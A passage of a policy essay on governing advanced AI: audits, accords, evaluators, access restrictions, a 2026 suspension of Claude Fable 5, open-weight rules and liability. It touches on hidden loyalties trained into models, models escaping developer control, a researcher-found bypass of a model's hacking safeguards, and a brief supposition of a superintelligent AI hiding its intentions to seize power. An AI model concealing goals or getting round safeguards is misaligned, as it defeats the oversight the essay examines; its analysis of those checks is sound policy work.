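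The monopoly could quietly get around the rule by handing over its models late or keeping the most useful skills for itself. If it had trained a hidden loyalty into the original model, sellers might unknowingly pass that loyalty on to millions of customers, since further training does not necessarily remove it. Sellers who held the weights and had their own computers could keep using their existing models if the monopoly cut them off. But they would also be extra targets for thieves, and each would have to screen its own customers.

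Researchers at Forethought have suggested Intelsat as a template for sharing ownership between countries. The United States and its partners founded the organisation in 1964 to run communications satellites. Each member's investment determined its share of the votes, so the United States began with about 61%. An agreement in force from 1973 limited any one member to 40% of the votes. The United States kept the leading role and got a worldwide network, while the other members got a service they could not have built alone and some control over it.

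American dominance had a practical limit because the other members owned their own ground stations, and a satellite call between two countries needs a station in each. An AGI project would not depend on its members in the same way. Its chips, its weights and most of its staff might all be in one country, whose government could send in the police and take over the project.

Part-ownership of a plant in another country can be worth little. In the 1970s, Iran bought an indirect 10% stake in Eurodif, a uranium enrichment plant in France, and lent a billion dollars for its construction. After the Iranian revolution in 1979, France did not supply Iran with enriched uranium, and the two countries argued over the money for more than a decade. Many people will be glad that France refused, but it could refuse because the plant was on French soil.

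The partners in an AGI project would need something that the host could not seize. They could put data centres in several countries so that no government could take all the computing power, but each data centre with a copy of the weights would be another place where the weights could be stolen. Some partners could also threaten to stop supplying essential equipment. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the chips themselves. This threat would be strong while the project was growing, but much weaker once it had all the chips it needed.

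### Auditors in Illinois

Auditors have less power than co-owners but can be much easier to introduce. In July 2026 Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315). *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of AI developers. It covers companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*.

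From 2028 each company must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and the auditor must report any significant departure from the law. An earlier text of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, barred the company and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other and prohibited fees that depended on the audit's result. The auditor could see all the material reasonably necessary, but the company could require the auditor to read it on company premises and could restrict note-taking.

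The same text covered models used only inside a company. Developers had to explain how they would manage the risks of internal use, and normally had to send the state a summary of their assessments every three months. This would give officials information about these models while rivals and customers could not see them.

But the Act was not designed to prevent coups. Levi and colleagues list the three kinds of conduct that can count as a catastrophic risk: a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. A chief executive who supervised a model while it broke into a ministry's computers could fall outside this definition, because a human would have overseen the attack and the model would have done as he asked. The earlier text also excluded risks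 from lawful activity by the federal government. Other laws forbid hacking and rebellion, but an auditor who checked a company only against this Act would have no clear duty to look for a coup plot.

Only the state's attorney general can enforce the Act. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The larger fine is 0.6% of a year's revenue for the smallest company covered and much less for the largest. A fine may persuade a company to file its reports, because it would bring bad publicity, but it would not deter someone who expected to control the government that imposed it. The Act's best protection against such a person is that an auditor or employee might expose the plan early. The law forbids companies to retaliate against employees in safety roles who report violations. However, the earlier text let companies redact trade secrets and security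 matters from the audit report, even in the copy that the attorney general could request.

TechNet, which represents technology executives, objected that Illinois would make private firms decide highly subjective questions without national standards. Supporters replied that specialist firms and large accountancy companies could do the audits. The Act does not require any audits before 2028.

### The White House accord

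The federal government chose a voluntary approach. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed a one-page accord, which Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) summarises. Each company promised to monitor its models during training and use, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. It also promised to bring in an independent auditor and have an independent board committee oversee the results.

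As written, these layers cover more than the Illinois audit, because the monitoring includes checking whether models do what their developers intend. But no court can enforce them. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary, although Trump called it morally binding. According to Crowell & Moring, the accord says only that turning the commitments into law may make sense "over time".

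Each company can also choose its own auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the signatories did not agree on a common auditor or testing method. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, adds that the accord does not define independence or say how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could have its safeguards assessed by the firm that designed them, or could leave its riskiest models out of the audit. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter rules, but her criticism fits the history of financial auditing. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal the next year, and Congress then restricted the other services that auditors may sell to companies they audit. In October 2026 California created its own process for validating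 AI auditors, which could fill part of the gap.

A committee of the board has more formal power than an auditor, because a board can dismiss the chief executive. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but he was back within five days, after more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. The employees could overrule the board because the company could not operate without them. If AI did most of their work, they would have less power to rescue a chief executive or to stop one. Outsiders can also put pressure on boards. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Nvidia reinstated its chief executive in November 2026, 11 days after he resigned, after President Trump lobbied the board directly.

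Under the accord, the companies will also meet regularly to agree on standards, which may make these rivals less eager to expose one another. Crowell & Moring report that plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits accusing developers of coordinating to slow down AI.

iDNES.cz reported that the signatories had promised to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, so in early December it was too soon to say whether they had kept their word. A company that hires an auditor can later narrow the auditor's task or end the contract without breaking any law.

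### Evaluators who stay inside the company

An embedded evaluator works at the company all year and can watch training and internal use as they happen, whereas an auditor who visits once a year may arrive months after a plot began. The evaluator could ask why somebody had stopped keeping records for one group of computers, or why a model followed different rules for the chief executive than for everyone else. With access to the weights and training data, she would also be better placed to search for hidden loyalties than an outsider who could only send the model questions.

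American bank regulators have long placed examiners inside the largest banks, with mixed results. Carmen Segarra, an examiner assigned by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York to Goldman Sachs, lost her job in 2012. She said her superiors had pressed her to soften a finding about the bank's policy on conflicts of interest. The New York Fed denied this, and a court dismissed her lawsuit. If her account is true, she had the access she needed, but her superiors were unwilling to use what she found.

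Evaluators therefore need an employer that the company cannot influence and a legal right to report directly to several authorities. The company could still lock them out, so a rule could require evaluators to confirm every week that they still have full access, and require public officials to investigate if a confirmation doesn't arrive. This would help only if the officials were not part of the plot. Each evaluator with access to the weights would also be one more person who could leak them.

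### Regulators that can act without each other's permission

If the federal government fails to restrain a company, a state can try. A plotter then has to evade or win over both governments, if the two are independent. In the United States they are only partly independent, because Congress can override state laws, and it was considering doing so before the audits in Illinois had begun.

The FRONTIER Act, which members of both parties introduced in the House in July 2026, would bar states from imposing new audit, incident-reporting and risk-disclosure requirements on AI developers. On 19 November one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, published a summary of a revised version that would let stricter state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). She had not released the full text by the end of the month. Illinois might have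 lost its audits under the original wording, but the revision could allow a stronger state law to remain in force alongside a weak federal one.

The White House has also put pressure on states directly. In February 2026 it told the leader of Utah's Senate that a bill to make developers publish safety plans and report incidents was "unfixable". Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill had passed a committee without opposition and then died in the Senate. Utah's Republican legislators may have had other reasons to drop it. The administration's opposition did not stop Illinois from passing a stricter law a few months later.

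Overlapping regulators could make the AI industry more concentrated by driving out small developers. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, argued in December that inconsistent state rules are hardest on small companies, according to Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. This matters less for laws like the one in Illinois, which exempts companies below $500 million in revenue from its heaviest duties.

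Congress may become a stronger check in 2027. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Lau and colleagues report that incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies. A committee can demand documents and testimony without the president's consent. New laws are harder to pass. Members of both parties support compulsory rules for frontier developers, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) says that divided government makes their scope and timing uncertain. If Trump vetoed a bill and every member voted, overriding him would take two-thirds of each chamber. Based on the results Lau and colleagues give, every Democrat would have to vote in favour, along with about 31 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans.

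A subpoena, a fine or a court order restrains a powerful person only if officials enforce it. Democracies have usually been able to rely on this, because a leader who defies the courts needs many others to defy them too. They could rely on it much less if AI systems loyal to the leader did the work of the police and the army. A government can guard against this by buying such systems from several developers, having independent experts search each one for hidden loyalties, and making sure that no single person can command them all. It would have to do this before it depended on the systems, while soldiers and officials could still refuse to help anyone who tried to block these safeguards.

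## Tools for restricting access and what each one costs

A restriction that keeps powerful AI from terrorists and hackers nearly always also keeps it from some people who would use it well. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, call this the misuse-use trade-off. A restriction is better the more misuse it prevents for each legitimate use it blocks. By that standard some tools do well and others very badly, and a tool that is worth having one year can do harm the next.

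### Measuring the trade-off

Anderljung and Hazell judge a restriction by multiplying two ratios. The value ratio divides the total harm from misuse by the total benefit from legitimate use. The targetedness ratio measures how much more the restriction affects misuse than legitimate use. It depends on how often the restriction catches each kind of use and how much difference it makes to the people it catches. The product is the harm prevented divided by the benefit lost, so a result above 1 favours the restriction, before counting the cost of running it.

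Here is an example with invented numbers. In one month, an AI service receives a million legitimate requests about computer security, each worth $1 to the user, and 1,000 malicious ones, each of which would lead to $2,000 of harm. The value ratio is $2 million to $1 million, or 2. A filter blocks 90% of the malicious requests and 5% of the legitimate ones, so a malicious request is 18 times as likely to be blocked. Blocked attackers find equally good help elsewhere 60% of the time, so blocking a malicious request prevents 40% of its harm on average. Blocked legitimate users lose 80% of their benefit. The targetedness ratio is therefore 18 × 0.4/0.8, or 9, and the product of the two ratios is 18.

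| Filter | Harm prevented | Benefit lost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate: blocks 90% of malicious and 5% of legitimate requests | $720,000 | $40,000 | 18 |
| Strict: blocks 99% and 30% | $792,000 | $240,000 | 3.3 |
| Moderate, when attackers find help elsewhere 95% of the time | $90,000 | $40,000 | 2.3 |
| Strict, when attackers find help elsewhere 95% of the time | $99,000 | $240,000 | 0.4 |

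In the second row, the strict filter still has a ratio well above 1 but is the wrong choice, because it prevents $72,000 more harm than the moderate filter and loses $200,000 more benefit. A regulator therefore has to examine each increase in strictness separately. In the last two rows, somebody has published a comparable open-weight model, and the strict filter does more harm than good even though neither the filter nor the attackers have changed.

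Even a good filter would mostly inconvenience innocent people. The moderate filter blocks 50,000 legitimate requests and 900 malicious ones, so about 98% of the blocked requests are legitimate. User complaints alone therefore do not show that a filter is badly designed.

Anderljung and Hazell expect measures that act later, such as spam filters and prosecutions, to be better targeted, because by then someone knows how a person used the AI. They would restrict access to AI itself when later measures are too weak, the possible harm is great, and the restriction would block little legitimate use.

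One of their examples meets the first two conditions. In 2021, two researchers reversed a setting in a drug-discovery program so that it looked for poisonous molecules instead of avoiding them. Within hours, the program had listed more than 40,000 on an old laptop, some predicted to be deadlier than the nerve agent VX. Anderljung and Hazell would offer such programs only through a service that hides very toxic results from users without special approval. But the researchers had built theirs from public data and software, so a determined chemist could do the same. Anderljung and Hazell accept this, and think checks on companies that make chemicals to order are probably more important.

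### Identity checks and monitoring

A company that runs a closed model can check who its customers are, filter their requests and search its records for signs of crime. These measures make it harder to misuse the model through the company's service, but they have no effect on downloaded or stolen weights.

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it deliberately set its filters, called classifiers, to block many requests that were probably harmless (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). The company wanted a margin for error, so that someone who partly fooled a classifier would still get nothing useful for an attack. It later had the older Opus 4.8 answer blocked requests, so legitimate users lose less when a classifier blocks them by mistake.

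A company can identify misuse more accurately by judging an account on several requests instead of one. Suppose a classifier flags 5% of legitimate requests and 90% of malicious ones, and the company investigates only accounts whose last three requests were all flagged. If each flag is independent of the others, the company will investigate 73% of attackers and about one in 8,000 ordinary users. It would investigate a far higher share of professional security testers, because their work routinely involves suspicious questions. This is a reason to let them prove their identity in advance.

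Companies can do this only if they keep records. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that it began keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days so that it could investigate attempts to get around the safeguards, and acknowledges that this had a real downside with customers. Storing conversations and identity documents also creates a new risk that a single breach will expose many customers' private information. In October 2025, the messaging company Discord said that hackers might have obtained pictures of about 70,000 users' identity documents, most of them submitted to prove age.

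Identity checks let the developer decide who counts as a real security researcher, and they create a record that governments can demand. Anderljung and Hazell point out that monitoring works best when attackers don't know its details. That secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a company is refusing people unfairly.

### Releasing a model in stages

A developer can give a new model to a few users first and let in more as it learns how people use it. OpenAI released the weights of GPT-2 in stages in 2019, publishing four versions of increasing size between February and November. If serious misuse had appeared that summer, OpenAI could have withheld the largest version but could not have recalled the smaller ones. The developer of a closed model can also withdraw access it has already given.

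In June 2026, Anthropic released the same underlying model to the public as Fable 5, with strong safeguards, and to a small number of defenders in Project Glasswing as Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards. Later that month, the US government asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

While it lasts, a staged release stops nearly everyone from using the model as a service and stops everyone from downloading it. It doesn't prevent theft, and each new partner is another organisation from which somebody could steal access. The most serious failure is a vetting mistake, because a single wrongly approved customer gets the version with the fewest safeguards. Whoever chooses the partners also gains considerable power. If only one of two competing banks can test its systems with the best model, the other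 is easier to attack and may lose customers as a result.

### Security standards for weights

Governments could require developers to meet a level of security before they train or store a dangerous model. Level 3 on RAND's security scale is intended to stop crime syndicates and well-resourced terrorists. The EU's AI Act already requires, in general terms, that developers adequately protect models that pose a "systemic risk" and the computers that hold them. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses such a risk.

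Weight security prevents theft of a model's weights and blocks very little legitimate use, since customers who send questions to a service do not notice how the company guards its weights. Some outside researchers who need the weights lose access, and the company's own staff work more slowly, but the main cost is money. Anderljung and Hazell argue that very large potential harms justify spending more to design a measure that hardly affects legitimate users, and weight security fits that description better than any other tool here. It is useless for a model whose weights are public.

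If every developer buys the same product to comply with a common standard, a flaw in that product can expose them all. In 2020, Russian spies hid malicious code in an update to SolarWinds' network-management software, and up to 18,000 organisations installed it, including several US government departments. A standard that specifies the result, such as surviving an attack by professional testers, leaves developers free to use different methods. Strict standards also favour large companies, which can spread the cost over more customers, and give influence to the agency that certifies compliance.

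### Chips and large computing clusters

Controls on chips limit who can train new models, including developers who would publish the weights, but they do not restrict access to models that already exist.

The US Commerce Department extended these controls on 16 November 2026. Chinese companies could previously avoid restrictions on buying advanced chips by renting them in another country. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), exporters now need a licence to supply chips to any data centre that will give companies based in China, Russia, Iran and certain other countries more computing power than about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide. Data centres must also investigate who owns and controls their customers.

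The rule is designed to restrain rival states and will hardly affect terrorists. A criminal could run GLM-5.3 on a single server with eight such chips, about a hundredth of the limit. To affect him, cloud companies would have to identify customers who rent just one server, including very large numbers of students and small businesses. In July 2026, Anthropic made a more indirect argument for chip controls. It argued that if Chinese developers have fewer chips, they will train fewer powerful models beyond the reach of American law, leaving fewer such models for people to misuse.

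The November rule lets the US government decide how much computing a company in a third country may sell, and to whom. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts chips for American companies that meet reporting requirements. A Brazilian university may therefore find it easier to rent from an American cloud company than to buy its own chips. Remote off switches in chips would add a technical single point of failure, which the rule avoids by relying on paperwork. Falling training costs will gradually weaken both kinds of control.

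### Government review before release

Reviewers who test a model before its release can act before anyone has misused or copied it. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order creating such a review for models with advanced hacking abilities. PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026) reports that he had postponed a signing ceremony less than two weeks earlier because he worried that a similar policy could weaken America's technological lead.

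The White House's order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) sets up a classified test of AI models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a draft from May would have allowed up to 90 days, while some people in the industry wanted 14.

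Developers do not have to take part in the review, and the order does not authorise officials to stop a release. It states that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises compulsory licensing. The review therefore prevents misuse only if a developer joins and then acts on what the testers find. The review is only a small inconvenience to legitimate users, who wait a month at most.

The order gives the NSA a great deal of influence, but the agency's job of protecting American computers conflicts with its job of breaking into foreign ones. The NSA kept the flaw behind EternalBlue secret for years because it was useful, and the agency could be tempted to do the same when an unreleased model finds a new flaw. The order partly addresses this by creating a Treasury-led clearinghouse where agencies and companies share information about flaws and coordinate repairs. It also requires officials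 to protect the models they test from theft and disloyal employees. Even so, an agency with early access to every leading model would be an attractive target for spies.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 12 June, ten days after the order, the government sent Anthropic a separate directive to end all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals, including those who worked for the company. According to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026), the directive came from the Commerce Department and required a licence to export the models to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check customers' nationality immediately, so it switched both models off for everyone.

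Anthropic's two statements give the fullest account of the cause. On the day itself, Anthropic said that the letter did not explain the security concern in detail, but that it understood the concern to be about a way of getting round Fable 5's safeguards. By 30 June, Anthropic could say that researchers at Amazon had found prompts that led Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The government had learned of their report.

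Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable ones, including GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model tested, even Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5, could write the demonstration. The suspension took Fable 5 away from what Anthropic described as hundreds of millions of people, and Mythos 5 away from defenders. If Anthropic's results are right, it prevented almost no misuse in return, because an attacker could have used any of the other models tested.

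Anthropic had an obvious interest in making the problem look small, and the government had some reason to be cautious. Officials could not know within a day how widely the method would work, and a trick that works on one task sometimes leads people to a more general one. Anthropic itself expects that somebody will eventually find a method that defeats a model's safeguards across a wide range of hacking tasks. But officials could have asked for the comparison with other models before imposing the suspension, or at least before extending it into a third week.

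Some American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier that blocked the Amazon method in over 99% of cases. The classifier also interrupted harmless programming work more often. Users still face these interruptions, although, according to Anthropic's evidence, anyone can get weaker models to do what the classifier blocks.

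Anthropic has since been drafting a common scale for such bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale rates a bypass by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily someone could discover it. The Amazon method would score very low on the first criterion, which measures marginal risk. An agreed scale might have prevented the suspension, but the companies that write it can also design it to favour their own interests.

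The episode shows how much depends on the person who can order a shutdown, because a mistaken order cuts off every customer at once, just as a breakdown would. The episode also pushed companies towards more intrusive identity checks. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls to establish users' nationality.

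Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but that the process should be set out in law, transparent, fair and based on technical facts. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) argues that any system for licensing weights should include free-speech protections, although it is unclear whether weights count as speech. American courts have generally required officials who license speech to use clear criteria, decide quickly and allow prompt review by a judge. Those safeguards would also have helped Anthropic's customers in June, whether or not a court treated weights as speech.

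### Conditions on publishing weights

The suspension worried developers who publish their weights as well as those who do not. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, thought the companies behind the July letter had reason to fear restrictions on open weights after what happened to Fable 5. Some people accused Anthropic of wanting a ban to protect its own business.

Anthropic replied that it had never advocated one. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that barring American businesses from using Chinese open-weight models would do nothing about misuse, because criminals and terrorists are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He proposed controlling chips, acting against large-scale distillation, and requiring all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, to undergo safety tests before release. Less capable models, such as those from universities and start-ups,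 would be exempt.

The proposal applies the same test to open and closed models, but it could block an open model while allowing a closed one with the same abilities. If a model turns out to be able to help a beginner make a dangerous virus, a company that sells it as a service can add filters, check its customers and ask for another test. A company that wants to publish the weights cannot rely on these measures, because users could remove the filters and would not have to identify themselves. Above a certain level of ability, compulsory testing would therefore amount to a ban on open weights unless developers find safeguards that still work once the weights are public. If the danger is real, this is a good reason for the test, but the test would also protect Anthropic and other closed developers from competition. The law firm Mishcon de Reya considers the company's concerns about hacking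 credible, but warns that restricting access may favour large AI companies without stopping sophisticated attackers.

Removing dangerous material before training is the most promising safeguard of this kind. Anderljung and Hazell note that users of early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion could turn off its safety filter by deleting a few lines of code. For version 2.0, its developer removed sexual images from the training data, which made the model less able to generate them even without a filter.

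Kyle O'Brien and colleagues tested this idea on language models in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They removed text related to biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models kept their other abilities and resisted attempts to restore the dangerous knowledge by training them further on up to 300 million words and word fragments. But they could still use such information if somebody included it in the question or let them search for it, so a terrorist group could give the model the right papers. The models were also far smaller than GLM-5.3.

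Chinese developers have begun to do something similar for hacking. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent reduced the hacking functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November 2026, and that Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Xiaojian Li, who founded the AI safety company Fangcun AI, told them that removing offensive material was a good balance between cost and effectiveness but "not perfect". Hacking ability is harder to remove than knowledge of a particular virus, because much of the knowledge needed to break software is also needed to repair it. Heavy filtering could therefore hinder defenders nearly as much as attackers.

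If many developers use the same list of dangerous topics, anything missing from the list will remain in all their models. Conditions on release also give power to whoever runs the tests and sets the pass mark.

Governments in the three largest AI markets have taken different approaches to open weights:

- The European Union exempts open-source models from some duties, such as giving technical documentation to companies that build on them. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, whose developers must assess and reduce that risk whether or not they publish the weights.
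- The United States has no general restriction on publishing weights. The November chip rule also formally repealed the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which, The Vanguard USA reports, nobody had ever enforced. That rule would have required licences to export the weights of the most capable closed models, but exempted published ones.
- China has proposed the most direct control, although only over exports. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) reports that the October draft would prohibit the export of certain AI technologies that write malicious code, and require licences for others, including some that find software flaws.

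The Chinese thresholds cover more than a model's size and ranking. According to Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), a Chinese law firm's analysis, a model could also need a licence if its training took at least 10^26 operations. Training on important Chinese data is a separate ground for control. Planned automatic licences for open-source releases would ease these controls, but the firm warns companies not to treat them as already in force.

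Chinese developers already have to register before they license weights abroad. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) cites a social media account affiliated with Chinese state television, which said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the process for releasing models openly by 22 October. The requirement has therefore not ended open releases, but it has let Beijing decide whether to release a model openly, which each developer used to decide for itself. Thorbecke makes the same point about the whole draft in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, arguing that Beijing is not shutting off the supply of open models but is making clear that it can.

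China could use export rules to keep dangerous models from foreign criminals, or to pressure foreign companies that depend on Chinese models. These rules do little to stop criminals inside China.

In the United States, the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes a bargain to reduce that dependence. AI companies would get the protection from antitrust law that they want in order to cooperate against theft and distillation. In return, they would have to publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after independent experts had assessed the risks. The models would have to be good enough to compete with Chinese ones but safe enough to publish, and the paper concedes that this range may be narrow. Attackers could download American models more easily, but would gain little if Chinese equivalents were already available.

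### Making developers pay for harm

Under liability rules, a developer whose carelessness contributes to an attack has to compensate the victims, but companies choose their own precautions. Anderljung and Hazell compare this with American credit cards. By law, a cardholder can lose no more than $50 to fraud. Banks bear the rest, so they have a reason to invest in preventing fraud.

The comparison works well for small, frequent crimes but poorly for catastrophes, because a company can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a company worth $5 billion has a one in 1,000 chance each year of enabling an attack that does $100 billion of damage. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but the company's expected loss is only $5 million, so it has little financial reason to spend more than $5 million a year on prevention. Compulsory insurance could narrow the gap, and an insurer that might have to pay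 $50 billion would want to inspect the company's security before covering it.

Victims also have to prove what happened. The evidence may be in the records of a company that runs a closed model, which gives the company a reason to keep fewer records unless the law requires them. If the attacker ran an open-weight model at home, investigators may never learn which model he used. A developer that publishes weights cannot monitor its users, so under strict liability it might stop publishing or move to a country where foreign victims cannot easily sue.

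The EU's revised product liability directive, which member states had to adopt by 9 December 2026, covers software and AI. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a business, so a hobbyist who shares a model would usually be exempt, while a company that publishes one to attract customers might not be. A victim would still have to show that the model was defective, and it is unclear how a court would apply that to a model that did what a terrorist asked.

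Liability affects all three routes, but only by changing what is profitable for companies. It gives more power to courts and insurers, and favours companies rich enough to survive a lawsuit. It creates little risk of a single point of failure, unless a few insurers come to dictate the same precautions to everyone.

| Tool | Route to misuse it narrows | Single point of failure it adds | Whom it empowers |
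|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks and monitoring | Service | A store of identity documents and conversations | Developers; governments that demand records |
| Staged release | Service and download, for a time | A mistake in vetting partners | Whoever chooses the partners |
| Security standards for weights | Theft | A security product that every developer uses | Certifiers; large companies |
| Controls on chips and clusters | None directly; fewer new models to download or steal | A remote off switch, if the chips have one | The governments that control supply |
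| Licensing or review before release | Service and download, if reviewers can block a release | A wrong decision that affects every user; early access to many models | The reviewing agency |
| Conditions on open weights | Download, for future models | A shared test or list that omits a danger | Testers; closed competitors |
| Developer liability | All three, indirectly | Few, unless insurers impose identical precautions | Courts and insurers; rich companies |

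### Whether to wait for a first serious incident

Restrictions on open weights would be easier to justify after an attack than before one. Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* that people worried about AI should wait before campaigning for a ban. He expects open weights to become unsustainable eventually, but thinks governments hate paying to prepare for a disaster and readily overreact once it has begun. In his view, a campaign now would use up political support and probably fail, while a ban would come with little campaigning after the first serious incident.

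Waiting makes sense only if the first incident is small enough to survive, and Alexander thinks it will be. Hackers might do billions of dollars of damage with open-weight models, but he argues that governments would act long before the internet collapsed. Most terrorists who have tried to use biological weapons have been very bad at it, and the median death toll in the attacks by non-state groups listed on Wikipedia is zero. He argues that AI will make such people twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective, and that an attack that killed two people instead of one would be enough to cause a panic. He makes an exception for a superintelligent AI that wanted to seize power, because it would hide its intentions until it was ready.

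He also values the delay itself. Open weights let people own their AI instead of renting it on a company's terms, and defenders might manage better than he expects.

Alexander's main objection to his own argument is that biological attacks are very rare and AI is improving fast, so nobody may attempt one during the short period when AI is helpful but not yet catastrophic. To illustrate with invented numbers, if terrorists average one serious attempt every two years, and AI takes six months to go from doubling their effectiveness to multiplying it by a thousand, the chance of at least one attempt in those six months is about 22%. Alexander replies that AI would probably encourage more people to try. If it quadrupled the number of attempts, the chance would rise to 63%, which would still leave more than a one in three chance of no attempt, and so no warning. He adds that hacking would probably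 alarm governments first. It might, but a government frightened by hackers may write rules that cover hacking and not biology.

Weights also cannot be withdrawn after release, as Anthropic emphasises. The European Commission has the power to ask a developer to recall a dangerous model. The developer of a closed model could comply within hours, as Anthropic did in June, but if the model were open, everyone who had already downloaded it would still have it.

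A ban after the first incident would therefore leave every model published before it available to the public. Skilled groups might also make those models more dangerous after the ban. GLM-5.3 gained its hacking ability from further training of an existing model, which costs much less than training a frontier model from scratch. The Astral Codex Ten essay offers some reassurance that people with open weights can use a model but not improve on it, which is true of most individuals because they could never train a frontier model.

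A test result, as well as an incident, could trigger a restriction. Closed models usually reach a dangerous ability several months before open ones, and testers can measure it when they do. A legislature could decide in advance that developers may not publish weights above a specified level of biological ability until somebody has shown that the safeguards still work after people download the model. Such a law would do little harm while no open model was close to the limit, and officials would not have to write the rules in a hurry. It would still fail if developers in other countries ignored it, which is why Amodei thinks testing would have to include China. He believes China might cooperate on biological weapons because an epidemic would threaten its own people too.
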